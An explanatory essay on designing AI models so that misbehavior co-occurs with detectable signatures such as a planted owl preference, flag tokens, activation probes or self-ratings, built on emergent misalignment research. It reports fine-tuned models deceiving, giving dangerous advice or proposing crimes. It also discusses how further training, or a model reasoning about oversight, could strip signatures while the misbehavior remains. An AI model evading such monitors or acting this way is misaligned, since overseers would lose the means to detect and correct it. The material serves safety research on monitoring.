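# Designing models whose misbehavior is forced to co-occur with detectable signatures

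## What it means to tie misbehavior to a signature

Some AI safety researchers are trying to train language models so that misbehavior comes with a sign people can detect. For example, a developer might train a model so that, if it ever turns harmful, it also picks up a harmless habit that anyone can test for. One experiment used a preference for owls. Asking a model for its favorite animal is easy and safe. If a model that used to give varied answers starts to name owls, the developer has grounds to withdraw it and investigate, even if nobody has caught it doing harm. Such a habit is called a canary behavior, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

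A signature is anything an overseer can detect that should accompany misbehavior, such as the owl habit, a special token in the text, a report by the model on its own conduct, a pattern in the network's internal numbers, or a loss of ability. The coupling is the tie inside the model that makes the signature appear when the misbehavior does. Coupling changes the model to make misbehavior easier to detect, whereas an ordinary monitor examines the output of an unchanged model more closely. The open question is whether further training would remove the signature but leave the misbehavior.

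### Terms from machine learning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first and longest stage of training uses a huge amount of text and produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

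Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model in Lambert's example answers "Paris" after fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. A developer can use fine-tuning to install a signature, and someone else can use it to make a model worse.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things without example answers to copy, a reward function scores what it does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that at first switches a heater at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and after many attempts settles on a sensible rule.

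KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new model P and an original model Q, it is the sum, over all possible outputs x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero when the two are identical. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to penalize the model for moving away from the original. In its usual form, the penalty is largest for outputs that were unlikely before and have become common. An output that rises from 1% to 50% adds about 2 to the sum (with natural logarithms). Designers of signatures similarly use KL terms to keep ordinary answers mostly unchanged while adding the signature.

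A LoRA adapter is a small, removable set of weights added to a model to change its behavior. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues froze each original weight matrix W₀, trained two thin matrices, B and A, and added their product to get W₀ + BA. Subtracting BA restores the original model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this method reduced the storage for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adapters can also reasonably replace full fine-tuning in most experiments. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that they learn as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at the smallest possible size, but fall behind once a dataset exceeds what the adapter can hold.

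Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. At any one layer of the network, each token has its own list of them. A probe is a simple classifier that developers train to read a property from activations. The linear kind multiplies each token's activations x by a learned list of weights w and averages the results over the n tokens of the text:

score = (1/n) Σ wᵀx

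The developer converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and raises a flag if that number passes a chosen threshold. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Those probes read the user's request, so they detect misuse by people. A probe for the model's own misbehavior works the same way, but somebody has to find or create examples of that misbehavior to train it on.

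### Detection, false alarms and what goes undetected

Write M for misbehavior and S for the signature. Three quantities describe how well a coupling works:

- The detection rate, P(S|M), is the share of misbehavior that the signature accompanies.
- The false alarm rate, P(S|not M), is the share of acceptable behavior that the signature accompanies.
- The rate of undetected misbehavior is P(M)(1 − P(S|M)): how often the model misbehaves, times the share of those cases in which the signature is missing.

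A perfect coupling would have a detection rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0. A high detection rate alone means little, because a signature on every answer would achieve it. Axelsson's 1999 paper on alarms for computer break-ins, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a joke that calling everything with a large red nose a clown would identify every clown but also mislabel Rudolph the reindeer.

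Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are harmful. Checking for the signature catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Signature | No signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All answers | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, under 1%, mark harmful answers, but just five harmful answers in the million go undetected. Whether this is a good signature depends on what happens after a flag. If a second, more careful check takes few resources, the overseer can run it on the flagged 1% of answers and find nearly all the harmful ones. If every flag takes an hour of an expert's time or shuts a customer out, the signature is close to useless.

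Most flags are false because the base rate, P(M), is so low. Acceptable answers outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. Axelsson does the same calculation for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate, and finds that a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. For his imagined computer network, he concludes that the false alarm rate would have to be around one in 100,000, and he expects that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them. In the million answers above, raising the detection rate to 100% increases the share of true flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% increases it to about 49%.

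How realistic are the numbers? Harm as rare as one answer in 10,000 does occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026)

 covers, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. That is a finding about particular queries and not an average over all traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8% instead. The figure is the share of malicious requests from users, which serves there as a stand-in for the unknown rate of misbehavior by models. At 8%, the same signature would be right in about 89% of its flags.

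The 1% false alarm rate also needs checking. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Such prompts are a deliberately hard test, and ordinary traffic contains fewer of them. But a threshold that worked on one dataset failed on another, so a developer has to measure false alarms on the traffic the model will receive.

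Undetected misbehavior is harder to estimate because both factors in the formula are uncertain. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, a tester who samples 1,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior. The tester can measure P(S|M) only on misbehavior that somebody has already found or deliberately produced, and it may be quite different for kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to include.

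### Three strengths of coupling

A signature can go with misbehavior for different reasons, and the reason bears on how hard it is to separate the two.

The weakest tie is a correlation that nobody designed and no training maintains. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies the broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. An increase in one activation pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones without error. Artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern also changed the amount of misbehavior, so the correlation is more than a coincidence.

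A developer can also teach an association from examples, by inserting the signature into harmful answers and training the model to produce it in such places. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) do this with a single added token in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. The association may be very reliable on cases that resemble the examples, but a model could in principle write the same harmful answer without the token.

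The tie is strongest when the misbehavior and something valuable depend on the same weights, so separating them reduces the model's ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, aim for this by preparing a model so that training it toward harmful answers also damages its general competence, and that damage is the signature.

Strength in this sense is separate from the detection rate. The toxic persona pattern made no errors on the models in that study, even though it is a correlation that nobody designed. A dependence on shared machinery could show up in most cases but not all. Measuring P(S|M) once on an undisturbed model therefore cannot establish which kind of tie is present, and doing so requires measuring it again after applying pressure.

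### Harmful acts and changed models

Misbehavior can mean a single harmful act or a change in the model's dispositions. A flag token marks a single answer, which the provider can block. A habit such as mentioning owls marks the whole model. It may appear before the model has done any harm, but it doesn't show which answers are harmful, so the natural response is to stop using the model or retrain it.

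The choice also changes the arithmetic, because the base rate is now the share of models that are dangerous. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The best version of the monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 safe ones (2.0%). Its false alarm rate is twice that of the worked example, but about 98% of its alarms were correct because nearly half the test checkpoints were dangerous. The dangerous share would presumably be far lower among ordinary customers' fine-tuned models, so more of the alarms would be false. The error rates also depended on the training method. With a threshold set on LoRA adapters, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints from full fine-tuning.

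With a changed model, the overseer can at least repeat the test. Asking a hundred questions about animals gives a more consistent result than asking one, but it doesn't help the overseer rule out a well-behaved model that happens to favor owls.

### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is any training, selection or search that favors models or outputs without the signature. It can remove the signature by removing the misbehavior, which is what the overseer wants, or by breaking the coupling between the two. The overseer can't tell which happened from the number of flags alone. Suppose the 95 true flags in the worked example fall to 19. If harmful answers have dropped from 100 to 20 and the detection rate is still 95%, one harmful answer goes undetected. If there are still 100 harmful answers and the detection rate has dropped to 19%, 81 go undetected.

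Ordinary training is one source of such pressure, which may be unintentional. The people or programs that score a model's answers may mark them down for stray tokens or talk of owls. Lambert cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. A signature is such a regularity, and an overseer who rewards a model for showing fewer flags puts pressure on it.

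Later fine-tuning can also weaken the signature. A customer who adapts a model to legal work or customer service uses examples unrelated to the signature and may not know it exists. Other customers intend harm, and Wang and colleagues note in their case for self-destructive models that a small amount of harmful data can be enough to undo a model's safety training.

A person who holds the weights can retrain the model as often as they like and get its output without going through a provider. Xhonneux and colleagues leave this case out of the scope of their flag token, because a harmful answer is just as useful to such a person with the flag as without it. If the signature is instead a loss of ability, the model becomes less useful to the person using it, whether or not anyone is watching.

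The last source of pressure is the model itself. A model that can reason about how people oversee it may avoid producing the signature, even if nobody trained it to. It can do this while misbehaving, one answer at a time, without any change to its weights.

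## Signs that appear when fine-tuning makes a model misaligned

Some signs accompany misbehavior without anyone having designed them. The clearest examples come from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Emergent misalignment depends on trait entanglement, a link inside a model that makes training in one trait change how likely another is to appear. If such links are strong, an overseer can use them as signatures without having to build any, but if ordinary training breaks them, a designed coupling has to be stronger.

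### The insecure code experiment

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code and the assistant's replies. Each reply contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and that the reply did not mention. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

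The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers chose afterwards for their interesting answers, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate, and at that rate a tester who asks ten questions has about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

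Two controls helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough to produce the effect. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes also showed no broad misalignment on the original test questions. This code was still insecure, so the difference seems to lie in whether the examples imply an assistant that is helping users or one that is quietly harming them.

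At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues got the same effect from wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The effect can spread far from the training topic. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained on wrong advice about cars proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

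The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning produced it too, even though a score for each answer carries much less information than a full example. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the model already contained something that the training strengthened.

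### Finding a persona in the activations

To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large list. Each item, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and many features match a concept that people can recognize. The researchers trained theirs on the middle layer of GPT-4o and got 2.1 million features. They then searched for the ones that mattered:

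1. They gave the same 44 test questions to the model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation before from its average activation after.
2. They ranked the features by this increase and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the model with each candidate by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the layer's activations h at every token, which gives h + αd. A positive α in the original model shows whether the feature can cause misalignment. A negative α in the fine-tuned model shows whether suppressing the feature reduces it. They kept α small enough that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
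4. They took the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated each of them most.

The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" pattern, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. Several others respond to sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

This suggests how the entanglement arises. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on. When fine-tuning favors wrong answers, strengthening a character who would give them is an efficient way to fit the examples, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. This was partly visible in the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini writes out before it answers, which mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" more often after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong advice.

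The toxic persona can signal misbehavior that a list of test questions misses. It was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but deceived more in other tests.

However, finding the feature was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew what misbehavior they were looking for. They used that knowledge to choose the questions in the first step and to judge the steering in the third. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100. But an auditor who didn't know what misbehavior to test for would have to read through all 100 and guess which ones mattered.

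### How shallow is the change?

Wang and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and tried to realign it by fine-tuning it on good examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, training on secure code had cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, cut it to 0.5%.

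So 6,000 examples caused the change, and fewer than 150 almost removed it from the test results. We would expect this if fine-tuning had strengthened a character the model could already play and left most of its earlier behavior in place.

The repair was also uneven, since the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment and does less to reduce the original habit of writing insecure code. An overseer who relies on broad misalignment as a sign of that habit could therefore miss the habit, because a little training on another subject nearly removed the sign but left more of the insecure coding in place.

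In a later study, *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. According to the abstract, the rapid repair also largely disappeared. The number of examples needed for a repair is therefore an unreliable measure of how shallow the misalignment is, although the study doesn't show that length explains OpenAI's result, which came from different data.

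Dubiński and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by training them on insecure code, then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Models that looked aligned on the standard questions still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from coding, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. OpenAI's figures of 0.1% and 0.5% come from questions without such cues, so they may measure how well re-alignment hides misalignment in ordinary conversation rather than how much it removes.

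### Early signs

A sign is most useful if it appears before the harm does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona was already clearly more active with 5% bad data, when the test for misalignment still showed zero.

The rise in the activations at 5% may be an early warning of a real change that the test questions did not detect. The model did not misbehave on the test, so by that score alone the rise is a false alarm. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code did misbehave when the prompt resembled the training data. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams diluted the bad code with different material.

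Hallucination, or making up facts, may be another early sign. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical or mathematical data and saved a checkpoint every two steps. Another model scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malicious answers. With harmful medical data, hallucination rose sharply from step 2 and reached about 95, while malicious answers started at steps 14 to 16 and peaked at about 40. The researchers report that hallucination led by 18 to 22 checkpoints, but the starting points they give are only about seven checkpoints apart.

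The mathematics results show that this sign is weak. Hallucination rose above 60 there too, but malicious answers stayed below 1. An overseer who stopped every training run in which hallucination increased would have stopped these runs even though they produced almost no malice. A model trained on data full of errors is also likely to start making things up, so the sign may reflect the data more than the model's dispositions.

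The third sign is how the model rates itself when asked. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning them on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then re-aligned each model with correct answers of the same kind. At every stage, they measured how harmful each model's answers were and asked it to rate itself, without showing it examples of its own behavior.

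The model gave its rating in four ways. It chose between two words such as "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, marked how far it agreed with a statement, or answered an unrelated question in a language that indicated its rating. For the language test, the prompt assigned one language to harmless models and another to harmful ones. The main scores average all four methods, so they don't show how well the language test works alone.

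On a scale from 0 to 1 that covers honesty, helpfulness and four similar traits, the original models rated their own misalignment at 0.04, the misaligned ones at 0.53 and the re-aligned ones at 0.19. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rating and measured harmfulness was 0.79. The averages for harmfulness show where the two come apart:

| Training data | Harmfulness, misaligned | Harmfulness, re-aligned | Self-rating, misaligned | Self-rating, re-aligned |
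|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In the trivia models, re-alignment reduced the self-rating by about three quarters but harmfulness by only about two fifths. Most of that gap comes from the two smaller models, since the full-size one returned almost to its original level of harmfulness. The harmfulness score also counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, which is a severe measure. Designers of signatures still have to worry about this failure, because ordinary corrective training weakened the sign more than the behavior it was supposed to reveal, even though nobody trained these models to describe themselves as harmless.

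A model that has taken on a villain's character may rate itself as a villain would, without any ability to inspect itself. This makes little difference to an overseer as long as the ratings match the model's behavior. But these models had no reason to hide anything, and a model that did might rate itself falsely.

### When the effect is weak or uneven

A natural sign is only useful if it appears reliably, and emergent misalignment often doesn't. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse on 240 prompts. Only two models met this standard in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others met it in one run.

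The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The paper's title attributes the misalignment to training for too long. But the task was writing insecure code, so these early checkpoints had learned nearly all of the narrow misbehavior without yet showing the broad misalignment that might have alerted an overseer to it.

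Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all 12 models, usually early in training, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, because advice that endangers patients is already close to what the test prompts measure. That also makes the result a less impressive example of entanglement, since a sign closer to the misbehavior appears more reliably but reveals less that the overseer couldn't have tested for directly.

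Models that look equally misaligned can also differ in how they misbehave. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behavior b, they compared its rate r in the original model M and the fine-tuned model M′, and divided the increase by the room there was for one:

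Δ_b = (r_b(M′) − r_b(M)) / (1 − r_b(M))

For example, an increase from 50% to 70% gives 0.4. The researchers also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the original eight questions about emergent misalignment. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of zero on the questions but increased discrimination by 0.18.

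A single score therefore measures the overall size of the change fairly well but is a poor guide to which behaviors changed. Any natural signature has the same problem, because its detection rate depends on what counts as misbehavior. For example, a sign that tracks open hostility could easily miss deception.

One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, with an average increase of 0.001. The researchers suspect its unusual architecture, because their LoRA adapters modified the attention layers in only a quarter of the network. If so, the fine-tuning method explains the missing effect more than any resistance in the model does. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they also found no clear relation between the effect and model size. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which insecure code had a consistent effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

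Studies also disagree about what happens inside the models. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the adapter's weights when misalignment sets in. Rao and colleagues looked for it by comparing the direction of the weight changes just before and just after each training step. They saw one spike, around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior and didn't recur in later rounds of training.

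Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, had more success with attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. For each copy, they found the direction in the activations that separated misaligned from aligned answers. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction.

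Out of 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three versions. Two random choices of five would share even a single head only about 7% of the time. To test whether the heads influence behavior, the researchers replaced the output of each version's top five with that of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
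|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads clearly matter, and three kinds of bad advice relied on some of the same ones, which is encouraging for detection. But the rates come from nine prompts on one small model, and between 11% and 23% of answers stayed misaligned, so other parts of the network also contribute. The result is compatible with that of Rao and colleagues, because they looked for a moment in training when the weights turn, while the shared heads were found in the finished network.

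### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accidental link between traits takes very little work to loosen. The method adds to each training example a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

One simple demonstration used math problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these learns both habits. When every training example also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use Spanish only when instructed. Without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

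The same approach works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets, even the one about taste, caused some broad misalignment without this sentence. Adding it almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow trait they were trained on. Models trained on insecure code, for example, still wrote it but had largely lost the broader misbehavior that might have warned someone about it.

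The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most where the examples are surprising. Flawed code from a helpful assistant is surprising, and training can make it less so by changing the assistant's character in all contexts. If the prompt already describes the assistant as evil, the flawed code is less surprising, so training is less likely to cause a general change.

Two tests support this. In the first, a similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no protective effect. In the second, after a model had learned that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, showed a weaker effect. The educational control in the original experiment fits the same explanation, since its users also gave the assistant a harmless reason to write insecure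 code.

Inoculation confines the trait to certain contexts but doesn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models still misbehaved under prompts that resembled the inoculation, including harmless ones and even ones with the opposite meaning. Training on answers the model itself wrote, or on answers with written-out reasoning, reduced this misbehavior but didn't eliminate it. The educational control had the same weakness. After that training, GPT-4.1 looked aligned unless a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

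Mixing in good data can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. When a fifth of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In another test, a fifth of the data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model's answers were harmless when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

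The context of a detection test now matters as much as its questions. An overseer who knows what the model trained on can add matching cues to the test and bring the sign back. Without that knowledge, the overseer may see a clean result from a model that misbehaves whenever the subject of its training data comes up. Planted canary behaviors and signatures built into the activations have the same problem, because their link to the misbehavior could also hold only on prompts that resemble the training data.

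Better training data can confine the unwanted trait more tightly to the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues argue that the trait leaks into other contexts because every example carries the same instruction, so the model never sees where the trait should be absent. They gave the instruction only to examples that contained or might contain the trait, and paired examples they were sure were safe with various other prompts. Safe examples made up only 5% of the original data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. Averaged over five pairs of traits, leakage fell to the level of models trained only on safe data. The exact instruction still brought the trait back.

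## Planting a harmless canary behavior in a misaligned disposition

Broad misalignment is an unintended side effect of narrow bad training, and a little further training or one sentence in the training prompts is often enough to separate the two. A developer who wants a more dependable sign can choose one and train it into the model. The idea of planting something harmless to reveal a hidden problem comes from privacy research.

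### Random strings in training data

A language model can memorize private details from its training text, such as a credit card number in an email, and later repeat them to a stranger. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu et al., 2018) introduced a test for this. The developer inserts a random string, called a canary, into the training data, trains the model as usual, and then checks whether the model gives the canary a higher probability than similar strings absent from the data. Because the canary is random, memorization is the only likely reason for a large difference.

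In one experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion ways to fill in the nine digits, and Carlini and colleagues ranked them all by the probability the trained model gave them. They then calculated the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Here |R| is the number of possible strings, and the rank is the canary's position among them, counting from the most probable string at 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses someone with access to the model would need to find the secret.

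| Rank among a billion strings | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

The canary ranked first, so its exposure was the maximum, about 30. The second-ranked sequence differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

Even so, the model might not have written the number when completing the sentence, because its most probable next digit was 0 and the canary starts with 2. A test that only read the model's output could therefore have missed what the ranking found. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuned language models, partly because the formula can detect slight increases in probability that don't show up in the generated text.

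The formula would also work for habits. An overseer could rank "owl" against 99 other animals instead of waiting for the model to write the word. If "owl" moved from 50th place to first, its exposure would rise from 1 to 6.6, the maximum for a list of 100. Because the maximum depends on the length of the list, exposures from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into data with over a billion sequences, which did not affect the model's accuracy. The model showed no measurable memorization of the canaries inserted least often. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which puts it in roughly the top thousandth of possible strings by likelihood.

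### Strings that mark a benchmark

People who make AI benchmarks put a unique string, called a canary, in their files of test questions so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on something that contained it. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, and lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced BIG-bench's string.

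This doesn't prove that those models trained on the test questions. Articles about the benchmark were also supposed to include the string, so a model could have learned it from one of them. Developers also don't have to use the string to filter their training data. Google filters out benchmark questions by other means, and *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the strings can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test for a better score.

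*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same 28-character token in its public files and in its unpublished questions. Its maintainers look for an exact copy first and then for a near match:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length)

The edits are the single-character changes that turn one string into the other, and the length is the longer string's length. A copy with two wrong characters still scores 0.93. A match doesn't show where the model found the token. The maintainers treat a match as evidence of a leak only if the model's developers had no access to the public files, which may be hard to establish. A separate, secret token for the private questions would make the result easier to interpret.

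### From strings to habits

A canary can also be a behavior. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) looked for a way to tell whether a company uses its customers' documents in reinforcement learning after promising not to. Reinforcement learning of this kind mostly changes a model's style and teaches it little exact text, so a random string would be a poor canary.

Chen and colleagues' auditor puts a rare marker in some documents. When the marker is present, the auditor gives slightly better feedback to answers that contain an odd feature, such as a short row of emojis. If the company trains on those documents, the model should become a little more likely to produce emojis after the marker. To measure this, Chen and colleagues compared the log probability of the emojis with and without the marker and averaged the difference over many documents.

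They trained 100 models on each of two tasks, half of them with the forbidden documents. With canaries in 1% of the training data, the test caught 67% of the offending models on one task and 60% on the other, at a false alarm rate of 10%. These figures are rough because each comes from only 50 offending models. The confidence interval for the 67% runs from 33% to 77%.

The emojis reveal something about the company's data. A canary for misalignment has to respond to a change inside the model rather than to a marker in a document.

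### What makes a good canary

The canary behavior must be rare in ordinary models, or it will cause false alarms. Mentioning owls is a reasonable choice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about its favorite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. The model mentioned owls in 1.3% of answers, compared with 8.9% for wolves and 9.5% for cats.

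A habit that is rare in the original model may not stay rare after fine-tuning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on neutral data changed how often models named certain animals, and that this variation was strongly related to how often the models had named those animals before. A developer should therefore count how often the model mentions owls both before and after several kinds of harmless fine-tuning.

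The canary behavior should be harmless because customers may see it and testers will have to provoke it repeatedly. It should also be easy to measure. A program can search the answers for a word, but Nief and colleagues found that models trained to prefer wolves often named the wolverine, which a search for "wolf" misses.

Keeping the habit secret helps where possible, because a person or model that knows about it may be able to avoid it. Choosing the habit at random from a long list, as Carlini and colleagues chose their digits, makes it harder to guess. A love of owls would now be a bad choice for real use, because researchers have published so much about owl-loving models that future training data will probably include it.

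Even with a good canary, a positive result is only a reason to investigate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about test questions whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A system that gives the official answer may have accessed the answer key, but a coincidence or a software error could produce the same result. A system that cheats selectively may also avoid the question.

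### Training a model underneath a frozen adapter

In 2026, an independent researcher tested a way to attach a canary to a disposition. The aim is a model that behaves normally but shows a harmless trait Y, such as a love of owls, once something gives it trait X. The first test used writing in capital letters as X:

1. Train a LoRA adapter that makes the model show X. The researcher took the model's own answers to neutral prompts, converted them to capitals and trained an adapter of rank 32 on them. (The rank sets how much an adapter can change.)
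2. Collect about 1,000 neutral prompts with two answers each. One is the model's normal answer. The other is what the model writes when its instructions say that it loves owls.
3. Freeze the adapter, so that training can't alter it, and train the base model's own weights on alternating batches. With the adapter attached, the model learns the owl answers. With the adapter detached, it learns the normal answers.
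4. Remove the adapter.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the base model stays fixed and the adapter learns. If W stands for the base weights and BA for the adapter, the training looks for a W that keeps this sum low:

L(W + BA, owl answers) + L(W, normal answers)

L measures how badly the model predicts the answers it should give. The same W has to produce owls in one case and normal answers in the other, so it must respond to something that the adapter changes in the activations. The method works as intended if W responds to the state of writing in capitals, but fails if W responds to a peculiarity of that one adapter, which nobody else's fine-tuning will reproduce.

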